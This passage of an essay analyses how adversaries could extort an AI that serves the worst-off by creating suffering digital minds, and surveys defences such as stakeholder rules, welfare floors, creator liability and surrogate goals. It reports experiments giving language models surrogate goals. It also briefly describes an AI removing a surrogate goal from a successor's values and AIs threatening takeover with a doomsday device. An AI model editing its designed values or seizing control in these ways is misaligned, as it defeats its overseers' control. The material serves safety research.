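Copies raise a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or a further instance of the old one. Designers would presumably want C to keep a place on the list after moving to a computer. But *New in Draft* describes an AI person, Shriya, who installs her backup in a new robot body before the old one dies, leaving two of her. A rich Shriya might make thousands or even billions of duplicates, with variations that blur the line between copying herself and creating somebody else.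 If every copy of C inherits C's place, anyone with a stolen scan of C can make as many listed victims as they like. If only one copy can hold the place, an adversary can kill the original and keep the copy. A closed list depends on the assumption of a community of stably distinct individuals. According to *how robots and monsters might break* (2015), moral systems of every kind share that assumption, and moral thinking "goes haywire" without it.

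Closing the list may also make kidnapping more common, since adversaries who can't use D have more reason to seize C.

### A copy inside somebody else's experience

In the same online discussion, the contributor who defended the closed list posed a harder test by imagining an AI that works out a bargain among everyone alive when it starts. In one version, the AI measures each person's gain as a share of the most that person could gain, then makes the smallest share as large as possible. This is close to maximin with a closed list.

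To stop people from gaining power by wishing harm on others, the AI would bargain in two rounds. In the first, it would replace each person's utility function $u$ with

$$(N_i u)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} u(x_i, x', y)$$

where $x_i$ is everything that person $i$ experiences, $x_{-i}$ is what everyone else experiences, and $y$ is whatever nobody observes directly. The maximum is over all the experiences $x'$ that the others might have. A man who wants his neighbour to suffer is therefore scored as if the neighbour already suffered as much as he wished, and he has nothing to gain by bargaining for it. The result of the first round becomes the fallback for a second round, which uses everyone's real utility function.

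A critic asked what would happen if one user wanted to experience a fully detailed simulation of another user suffering. The simulation would be part of the first user's own experience, $x_i$, which the formula leaves unchanged. If the AI let the first user decide, the fallback would include a suffering copy of the second user, who might be horrified but could not stop it unless the first user gave way. The alternative is to treat the copy as a person and give it what it wants. Then somebody who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering would instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

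The contributor hoped that a better formula could exclude other users' minds, so that nearly any experience would satisfy the first user, because the AI could interpret anything as a simulation of the second. The critic replied that a user might want the simulation only if there was strong evidence that it really was the second user.

An adversary could exploit this gap by keeping a copy of C inside its own experience and offering to stop in exchange for something. The contributor's plan would forbid people to simulate anyone already alive without consent. But it would let each user fill a private utopia with newly created people of low status to lord it over, and nobody would bargain for these people because they would not be on the list. The contributor admitted that such utopias could be bad but preferred them to a universe of paperclips.

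### Excluding minds made to influence the AI

The AI could apply a test of origin, counting every mind except those that somebody created to change the AI's behavior. This test could include ordinary children but exclude D. In the example, the AI then refuses, and an adversary who expects this has no reason to create D.

Intentions are often mixed. If the AI supports poor families, some couples will have a child partly because of the support, and a strict test would exclude the child. A looser test that excluded only minds created solely for leverage would include D as soon as the adversary gave it a little paid work. An adversary could also buy a miserable mind that someone else created for ordinary commercial reasons. Designers could respond by excluding anyone whom an adversary keeps in distress for leverage, but then C would lose the AI's protection by being kidnapped.

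The test would misjudge some copies too. Suppose an adversary copies C without permission and torments the copy. The copy remembers C's childhood, believes it is C, and has done nothing that C has not done. The AI would protect C and ignore the copy because of what the adversary intended.

A test of origin also gives people a new way to do harm. A company that wanted to run a million digital workers at −10 without interference could write a memo claiming it had built them to pressure the AI. If the AI believed the memo, it would stop counting the workers. Someone who hated an existing community of digital minds could secretly pay for some of them to be created and then leak the payment records. Demanding better evidence would protect these groups, but it would also help adversaries who hide their intentions well.

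Maximin makes it hard to exclude minds created for leverage without making mistakes. Suppose ten of a million minds were created for leverage and the AI cannot tell which. If it excludes all million, it wrongs the 999,990 that were not created for that purpose. If it finds and excludes nine of the ten, the last can still be the worst-off mind and so determine what the AI does.

### Charging the creator

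It is more natural to penalize the adversary who created D than to exclude or discount D. Under a rule of creator liability, D would keep a claim to help, but only against the adversary. The AI would relieve D with whatever it would otherwise have given the adversary, and would take nothing from A, B or C to do so.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if AIs resembled humans in every morally relevant way, our having created them would not weaken their claims and would probably give us additional obligations to them. This offers some support for making creators bear the burden of helping their creations before strangers do, which is fair if creators owe them more.

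The penalty also deters adversaries. Suppose the AI withholds one unit of resources from the adversary for each point by which D is below zero. In an earlier example, an adversary with 100 to gain needed to succeed only 0.2% of the time to break even. Losing another 10 units after a failure would raise that figure to about 9%.

The AI has to reduce what it does for the adversary without counting the adversary as worse off. If it subtracted D's shortfall from the adversary's welfare level, a large enough shortfall would make the adversary the worst-off individual on the list, and a maximin AI would then help the adversary.

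Shulman and Bostrom suggest a related remedy for elections. If people could duplicate themselves at will, a constitution might require them to share their voting power with their copies, so that nobody could win by making more voters. Sharing works because votes are added together, but it would not protect an AI that serves the worst-off, since a mind with a millionth of a vote would still be the one the AI serves if it were worse off than everyone else.

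A maximin AI could instead average the welfare of the adversary and D and count them as one individual. Suppose the adversary is at 70 if the AI refuses and 90 if it concedes, and the average is 30 if the AI refuses and 45 if it concedes. The AI refuses, because the minimum is then 30, whereas conceding would leave someone else at 20. But the adversary could force a concession by making D worse off. If D would be below −30 after a refusal, the average would be below 20 and the AI would concede.

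People can evade liability if they have nothing to lose or if the AI cannot identify them. An adversary could pay a bankrupt stranger to create D, or build D on C's computer so that the AI held C liable. But liability does treat kidnapping and creation alike, since the AI can hold someone liable for tormenting either C or D.

If the rule applied to every shortfall, the parents of a child with a painful illness would lose the AI's help when they most needed it. Limiting the rule to deliberate harm would spare them, but the AI would again have to judge intentions. And if the creator cannot pay, D gets nothing, like a child left to starve because of a parent's debts.

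### A floor under counted welfare

Designers could also limit how badly off the AI can count anyone as being. "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" (Freeman, 2007) describes an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour, represents each person's utility as a whole number between zero and a maximum, such as 1,023, and then takes a weighted average. Freeman's aim was to compare different people's utilities, not to stop extortion. A fixed range helps with that comparison because it removes most of the freedom to stretch or shift one person's scale.

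A floor protects an AI that takes an average, because a single victim can alter the sum by at most 1,023 points. It protects a maximin AI much less. With a floor at zero, the AI counts D at 0 whether it refuses or concedes, so a plain maximin AI has no reason to concede and a leximin AI refuses. But the adversary can make the AI concede just by offering to raise D to 1 instead of 0.

Raising the floor limits what an adversary can take. If the floor is 25, the minimum cannot rise unless everyone is above 25, so a plain maximin AI has no reason to accept a demand that would leave C at 20. The adversary would have to ask for less and treat D better. A floor also helps against bluffs, because a liar can no longer overcome the AI's doubts by claiming more suffering. If the AI counts nobody as below −10, it concedes only when the probability that D is real exceeds 0.75.

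Scoring each mind on its own range can give trivial minds too much influence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some ways of giving every agent's preferences an equal say might count a digital thermostat as heavily as a complex mind. If the AI scored each mind's worst possible state as zero, an adversary could use a mind barely able to feel discomfort as a hostage. Such a mind would be easier to create than D and would suffer less.

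A floor at zero disadvantages the people whom maximin is supposed to help. The AI would treat somebody at −1 and somebody at −1,000 as equally badly off, and would use no resources to raise a person from −1,000 to −1. If an adversary holds a listed person captive, the floor limits the ransom, but it also leaves the AI with no reason to reduce the prisoner's pain unless it can bring them above zero.

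### Priority up to a sufficient level

A cap at the other end would make the AI treat everyone above a sufficient level as equally well off. If that level is zero, the AI first compares outcomes by the lowest welfare below zero. If nobody is below zero, it chooses the outcome with the larger total welfare.

This stops attacks that use contented minds. When a concession would raise D from 10 to 25, with the usual losses to A, B and C, an AI following ordinary maximin concedes. Under the new rule, the AI compares totals because nobody is below the sufficient level in either case. The total is 200 if it refuses and 115 if it concedes, so it refuses.

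This rule does not stop the basic attack, in which D is at −10. If a contented hostage no longer gave an adversary leverage, the adversary could make it suffer instead, so the rule would replace a harmless form of manipulation with a cruel one. The rule would also give no priority to someone just above the line. If the line is zero, a person at 1 has no stronger claim than a person at 80.

On the other hand, the rule does not depend on a mind's history. It protects a child born tomorrow as fully as an adult, treats a copy like its original, and gives nobody a reason to falsify an innocent group's origins. A floor has the same advantages. Neither approach prevents an adversary from using a kidnapped person in place of D.

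### Scoring options as if there had been no threat

Without a threat, A, B and C would have 80, 60 and 50, and D would not exist. An AI could score refusal using that world and compare it with what A, B and C would have after a concession. The minimum is 50 for refusing and 20 for conceding, so the AI refuses. Unlike a policy of refusing threats, this rule does not depend on whether refusal deters anyone.

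Taken literally, a rule to pretend that D does not exist would also stop the AI from rescuing D, because a rescue would make A, B and C worse off with no benefit that the rule counts. A better version keeps D in the calculation and ignores only the relief that the adversary would grant in exchange for a concession. The table assumes that a rescue would make A, B and C worse off by as much as a concession would.

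| Option | A | B | C | D, all relief counted | D, adversary's relief ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 80 | 60 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Concede | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Rescue D | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI counts all relief, conceding is as good as a rescue. An AI that ignores relief provided by the adversary rescues D if it can. If it can't, a leximin AI refuses, because refusing leaves the second worst-off at 50 instead of 20, while a plain maximin AI is indifferent between refusing and conceding. The AI would treat a kidnapped C the same way. It doesn't need to know why anyone exists, so forging records of a group's origin would achieve nothing.

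An adversary can get around the rule by designing D to suffer until a rival's laboratory closes, because the relief then comes from the AI's own action. An adversary could also use the rule to make the AI neglect a group of people. If it bought the only hospital that treats them and demanded an extortionate price, the AI would ignore the relief from every cure.

The AI must also distinguish threats from trades, or it would refuse ordinary trades such as paying a doctor, and an adversary can disguise a threat as a trade. Even when the AI correctly identifies a threat, if it cannot rescue D, then D goes on suffering although the AI could have stopped it by giving in.

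### The victim is innocent

These rules protect A, B and C by denying D something that C would get at the same level of welfare. But D neither chose to be created nor made the threat. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which holds that two beings that work the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. Excluding D because of its origin appears to violate this principle directly.

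They add, however, that equal status does not always require equal treatment. In an example close to D's case, a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them, while recognizing that they have the same moral status as similar minds. On this view, D can be entitled to rescue without being entitled to decide what happens to everyone else, just as a human hostage is entitled to help from the police but not to have the government change its laws at the kidnapper's request.

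This distinction is hard for a maximin AI to maintain. If the worst-off have absolute priority, any claim they have to be helped is a claim on everything others have above their level. To separate the two claims, designers would have to give up maximin for minds like D. They might, for example, forbid the AI to pay the adversary and let it take at most two points in total from each of A, B and C to help all such minds. C would then never fall below 48, however many victims the adversary created.

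A defender of maximin will ask why D, at −10, should get a share of six points when C would get far more if their positions were reversed. The answer must be that unlimited help would lead to more victims. That is a reason to adopt the limit, but D is not responsible for it, and if the adversary creates D anyway, D is worse off because of a policy that benefits others.

Freeman's design offers another way to count a mind without letting it override everyone else. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (2007), he gives the AI separate weights for helping people, which he calls compassion, and for harming them, which he calls respect. He expected an AI with equal weights to take money or even internal organs from one person to give to another who needed them slightly more. An AI with far more respect than compassion would do almost nothing, because nearly every action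 harms somebody a little. He guessed that respect should count about ten times as much as compassion. To set the ratio, he proposed showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing the victims' losses with the criminals' gains.

If conceding counts as harming A, B and C, their combined loss of 100 counts as 1,000 at Freeman's ratio. An adversary offering 10 points of relief per victim would then need 101 victims instead of 11. D would still count, and the AI would help it whenever the loss to others was small enough. But the same weighting could also protect an adversary who had already taken what it wanted, because taking it back would harm the adversary.

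Freeman does not say in either of these posts whether the AI would also serve people born after it starts work. His weights would matter either way, because they protect people from being sacrificed for each other as well as for newcomers.

### The case for a wide list

An AI that excludes too many minds could do more harm than the attack. Suppose a trillion digital minds are at −10 because a company finds them profitable, and the AI could raise them all to 50 by lowering C from 50 to 49. An AI with a closed list of only A, B and C would leave the trillion minds at −10. An open list would lead it to help them, but also to give up A's, B's and C's 100 points for a single D.

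Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV) is a proposal for avoiding such neglect. Coherent extrapolated volition would be based on the informed wishes of existing humans only. SCEV would extend this to every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including animals and digital minds, and would add new beings as they come into existence.

The argument for it starts from an analogy. Few people would accept an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of its developer's chief executive, or only those of men, and relied on them to care about everyone else. Humans have treated animals much worse than most groups of humans have treated each other, so there is even less reason to trust humans to look after all other kinds of minds. Digital minds would also be unusually easy to mistreat on a vast scale, partly because they may be less able than humans to resist or escape. An AI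 that gave digital minds no weight might create suffering ones inside its own software.

Critics object that most people would vote against SCEV, so imposing it would be undemocratic. Its defenders reply that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and that a humans-only electorate leaves most of those affected without a vote.

SCEV guards against one kind of manufactured stakeholder, minds created because they are easy to satisfy. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with simple wishes and satisfy those. SCEV therefore has it consult only the beings who exist when it decides. These beings can foresee that any new minds will join those consulted, so they have reason not to approve creating huge numbers of them.

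This safeguard does not apply to D, because an adversary would not ask anyone's approval. D would join the list at once, and under SCEV it would do so even if it were a doubtful case. Supporters expect the AI to prevent astronomical suffering because the victims' desire to escape it would count extremely heavily, and an adversary would rely on that same weight. One victim's influence would depend on how the AI combined so many wishes. SCEV does not call for maximin, and if the AI simply added the wishes together, one D would have little influence among billions.

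Even the argument's proponent does not conclude that developers should definitely attempt SCEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them and mistakenly fail to notice their suffering. Another error could reverse the goal, so that the AI maximised what every sentient being least wanted. Attempting to include animals and digital minds might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

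### Controlling the creation of minds

If nobody could create D, designers would not have to choose between excluding innocent minds and giving in to adversaries. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing a limited number of permits or requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. They think similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. A bond would also prevent creators from escaping liability by claiming they cannot pay, because they would have to provide the money before creating a mind.

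In their later list of tentative propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say that society must prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives because of how others would treat them or how they were built. They would apply this even to a mind likely to be miserable that would approve of its own creation, since a designer could engineer the approval. They suggest a counterpart to child protection services for minds that somebody might imprison or abuse inside a computer.

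Enforcement would have to reach privately owned machines. To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman propose that a digital mind with full access could inspect a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories. The inspector's source code could be public so everyone could check how it worked. They acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

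Permits, bonds and shared votes all require officials to count minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if someone had tried to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to circumstances it does not fit. For example, if Shriya varies her duplicates slightly, an official has to decide whether she needs one permit or a billion.

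Other recent proposals concern what developers should build. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the danger of creating AI systems that threaten humanity interacts with the danger of mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, and that developers of such systems will find it very hard to avoid both. The rules in this area face the same conflict, since those that protect people from D most reliably also abandon D the most.

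In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products, and thinks AI agents should have no more rights than his laptop. If ordinary programs never pleaded for mercy, people would be suspicious of one that did, which might make bluffing harder. But an adversary would ignore this advice, and a developer who suppressed every sign of distress in a system that could suffer would make its suffering harder to find.

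Regulation would have to be almost perfect to protect a maximin AI, since one victim can be enough to steer it. If regulators stopped 99.9% of attempts to create a victim, 3,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

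## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

If some adversaries will threaten the AI whatever regulators do, designers could give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make adversaries aim their threats at something harmless instead of at what the designers care about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent called Alice who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and a second agent, Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice makes herself also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out this threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

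### Making the harmless threat pay

Alice's new goal should almost never affect her when nobody is threatening her. Baumann chose the sphere because such spheres rarely occur by accident. He also suggests a trigger, so that Alice objects only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat.

The harmless threat must also be at least as profitable for Bob as the harmful one. The adversary in the earlier example gains 100 from a concession, spends 1 on making a threat, and spends 20 on carrying it out if the target refuses. If the target concedes 30% of the time, the threat earns the adversary 15 on average. A harmless threat that costs 19 to carry out earns 15.7 if the target concedes to it just as often, so the adversary should prefer it.

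A surrogate goal that was much easier to threaten would attract new threats. If carrying out the harmless threat reduced the threatener's payoff by only 1, the threatener would gain 28.3 on average, and making threats would be worthwhile even against targets that rarely concede. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", leaving threats about as attractive as before. He also warns against making threats less attractive, because adversaries might punish an agent for doing so, and they would direct the punishment at its original goal.

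### Where the idea came from

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group concerned with reducing suffering. According to its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Baumann published the first post about them in 2017 and coined the term.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about fates worse than death, meaning outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that could produce such a fate. An AI that contains an exact description of human values, $V$, is too close to such a design, because an error as small as one flipped bit could make it minimise $V$ instead of maximising it. Such an AI could also identify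 the most effective threat against itself.

One apparent remedy is to give the AI the utility function

$$U = V + W$$

where $W$ makes the worst possible event the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper. An AI with its sign flipped would then fill the universe with paper, and extortionists would threaten to write the string. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI would notice that the paper is dangerous only because $W$ mentions it, and would leave $W$ out of any successor it built. He preferred the proposal that Sotala and Gloor report, to leave fates worse than death out of what an early AI represents, which would not suit a maximin AI.

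Baumann replies that Alice could commit herself to keeping her new values. An updateless agent would not need new values, because it could take threats about spheres seriously as its best policy. That answers the objection for extortion, but not for Yudkowsky's other worry. If the surrogate is in the agent's policy but not its utility function, an error that flips the function's sign still produces an AI that minimises $V$.

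### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) treats the idea more generally and formally. In its setting, people send representatives to play a game for them and can agree beforehand to change the representatives' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

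The next table extends the earlier example, assuming that a concession lowers the target's payoff by 100 and that carrying out the harmful threat lowers it by 300. Each cell lists the adversary's payoff, then the target's.

| Target's response | Harmful threat | Harmless threat |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes | 99 / −100 | 99 / −100 |
| Refuses | −21 / −300 | −20 / 0 |

If the target concedes 30% of the time, switching to the harmless threat raises the adversary's average payoff from 15 to 15.7 and the target's from −240 to −30. Neither side would lose from the switch at any other concession rate, as long as the rate is the same for both threats. The two sides therefore don't have to agree on how likely the target is to concede.

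*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players can both gain in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and they crash if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving is always better.

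Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips determine what they really do. For example, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8.

| What the players choose | Ordinary game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
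| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When both write "dare", a lottery gives them a five in twelve chance of a real crash and otherwise makes both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff in the last column is half the ordinary payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same choices with payoffs on a different scale, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will choose as they would have before. An agreement to toss a coin over who swerves would be harder to reach, since a player who expected the other to back down would see no reason to accept it.

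The gain comes from the option to concede, which produces a total of 8 when every other outcome produces 6 or less. Without that option, payments between the players could not improve the game for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could instead sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both did, they would actually swerve, but paying the outsider would leave each of them at −9, the same as a crash. If the outsider thinks each player dares one time in six, the security is worth two thirds of a point, and the players share that price whatever happens.

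### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend a certain sum spreading rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat.

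For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers in which the model had to recommend either giving in or refusing. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to severe, credible threats and to ignore silly ones.

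The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to give the same answers to ordinary threats and threats to burn money, then tested it on the other 32. The remaining two split the work into separate prompts. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten text. Because the last prompt did not mention surrogate goals, the model could not dismiss the threat as harmless. In one of these two methods, the researchers also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

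Fine-tuning came closest to matching the models' usual responses, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers scored each method by the squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

A model with a surrogate goal might also start protecting banknotes when nobody has made a threat, perhaps by campaigning against artists who burn money. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 further situations. The table gives the approximate change in how often the models acted to stop money from burning.

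| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, model reasons first | Just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, no reasoning | More than 10 |

The simple prompt also greatly reduced Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of its 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

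The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, so these results concern models well behind today's. Each scenario also came with a ready-made harmless counterpart and only two possible responses. If the restaurant owner could also run advertisements to counter the rumours, it would be unclear which response to the threat of burning money would correspond to that. No adversary in the experiment chose which threat to make. The results are good evidence that a model can be made indifferent between the two kinds of threat, but they don't show whether real adversaries would notice the harmless option, believe it would work and use it.

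### Why adversaries might not switch

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that surrogate goals might fail to redirect threats if an adversary knows more than the target about the resources each threat would take. If designers think the harmless threat takes slightly fewer resources, but the adversary knows a way to make the harmful one with even fewer, the adversary will keep using the harmful one. Designers can allow for this by making the surrogate more attractive to threaten, but that leads to more extortion.

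The other difficulty is that people infer what an agent values from what it does. Alice visibly avoids death every day, but if her surrogate goal works as intended, she hardly ever does anything about platinum spheres, so Bob may doubt that she cares about them. To convince him, she could waste some money on preventing them, or, if she were an AI, her designers could let him inspect her program.

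The full version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds two more difficulties. First, people in a fight assume that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts nearly everyone, so an opponent would not believe someone who claimed to dread a light tap on the chest even more. Second, a punch can also knock a person out and end the fight, which a tap cannot do. The second difficulty may matter less for D, because torturing a digital mind has fewer such side effects than a punch. The first may matter more, because an adversary who assumes that any humane AI cares about suffering may never look for a surrogate.

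In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks when agents would agree to safe Pareto improvements. An agent that no longer suffers when bargaining fails might demand more, as an insured driver might take more risks. If others expect this, they may refuse to take part unless the agent makes the same demands it would have made if they had refused. Or they might set a stricter condition, that the agent make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that they would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

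If it is, timing matters. An agent that chooses its demands after adopting the surrogate goal will care about threats against the surrogate, so it has a reason to moderate those demands. Designers have less reason to moderate the agent's demands if they choose them before it adopts the goal, because they know they will soon be safe from threats. Developers could also block surrogate goals by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval is sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change.

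The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common, but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can favour either side. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes "renegotiation", in which agents keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if the demands clash. In the Center's example, one AI demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they would make the same demands, but if they failed to agree, each would try to take over without the device. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which every agent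 would choose to take part. One is that agents can check how another agent's commitments would have responded to different commitments, which may be difficult in practice.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic question of whether an agent should use a surrogate goal just because it improves on the agent's default strategy. A third strategy might be better than both. For the AI that D's creator wants to steer, refusing all threats is an obvious candidate.

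### A dummy on the stakeholder list

No published work appears to apply surrogate goals to a maximin AI, so we can only judge the idea by reasoning about the running example. The most direct approach would be to add a dummy stakeholder, S, which has no mind, to the list. The AI normally counts S as being at 100, above everyone else, but counts it as lower if an adversary makes platinum spheres. Suppose the adversary threatens to bring S down to −10.

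| | A | B | C | S | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 80 | 60 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Concede | 40 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

The AI concedes, so A, B and C lose as much as they would have lost to a threat involving D. But if the AI refuses, by mistake or because it cannot meet two demands at once, using the dummy means that nobody suffers.

The adversary will use S only if S can fall as far as a real mind can. If S cannot fall below −100 and a rival has already threatened to bring it that low, the adversary can outdo the rival by creating D at −110. Designers could let S fall without limit, but each step down would have to take the adversary no more resources than making a real mind equally miserable.

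A designer might instead keep S permanently at −1,000, hoping that no victim would rank lower. S would then take resources from A, B and C, as a hard-to-help victim does, even though S feels nothing. If nothing could raise S, a plain maximin AI would ignore what happened to anyone above −1,000. An adversary who could create a mind at −1,001 would still succeed.

Even a dummy that starts at 100 becomes a burden once somebody carries out a threat against it. Alice adds her two goals together, so a sphere she can't do anything about lowers the value of all her options equally and leaves her other choices unchanged. A maximin AI considers only the worst-off, so with S at −10, it would take nearly everything from A, B and C to destroy the sphere. It might also remove S from the list, which would raise the minimum to 50 and harm nobody. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore especially strong here,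 and an adversary who expected the AI to remove S would go back to creating D.

### Designs that might work

The dummy could be kept if its losses were permanent and the AI followed leximin. Once an adversary had carried out a threat, S would be at the same level under every option, so leximin would disregard it and compare the real individuals. The AI would use no resources to raise S, because S would be at 100 before a threat and nothing could raise it afterwards. The AI would still have a strong reason to stop anyone from making spheres, so it might police platinum as strictly as it would police computers. Baumann's trigger would reduce this problem by counting only spheres made to carry out a threat, if the AI could recognise threats reliably.

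A better design leaves the dummy out and gives the AI a policy for responding to harmless threats. According to the Center's agenda, an agent can do this without changing its preferences. If an adversary threatens to burn money, the AI works out how miserable a mind the adversary could have created for slightly more money, and responds as it would to a threat to create that mind. To imitate torment that is already under way, the adversary could burn a little money every hour until the AI conceded. The design resembles the three-step method, which had the fewest side effects in the experiments. It adds nothing to the stakeholder list, so it can't introduce a new worst-off stakeholder, and an adversary who wants to make a worse threat can always make a harmless version for slightly less money.

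The AI would have to choose policies rather than acts, because an AI that judged each act by its results would see that burning money hurts nobody and would refuse to concede. It would also have to be almost equally likely to concede to a surrogate threat and to a threat involving D. With a concession worth 100 to an adversary and a total cost of at most 0.2 for making D and running it after a refusal, the adversary would choose D even over a free surrogate if D were more than about 0.2 percentage points more likely to succeed. A gap of three percentage points would be worth 3 to the adversary, at least 15 times what D costs. Designers could make the AI slightly less willing to concede to threats involving D so that adversaries would prefer the surrogate, but D would then be a little more likely to suffer if an adversary ignored the surrogate.

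This policy could support a general refusal to give in to threats. In an earlier example, a maximin AI had a 60% chance of facing a threat if it conceded and 55% if it refused. Conceding was better, with an expected minimum of 20 against 17. If half of the adversaries in each case threatened to burn money instead, refusing would be better, with an expected minimum of 33.5 against 26, because half of the failed threats would hurt nobody. For this to work, the AI would have to refuse both kinds of threat, and some adversaries would have to hope that it might give in to either.

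Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate that would do good if an adversary carried out the threat. The AI might respond to a threat to buy medicine for the poorest people as if it were a threat to create D, so that carrying out the threat would help those whom maximin is meant to serve. He considers this version especially fragile. An AI that wanted the medicine bought would have reason to provoke such threats and then refuse them, and adversaries who realised this would stop making them.

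All of these designs work only if the adversary wants the concession and doesn't care whether D suffers. A sadist would still rather create D than a sphere. Neither the company with unhappy workers nor the saboteur makes a threat the AI could redirect.
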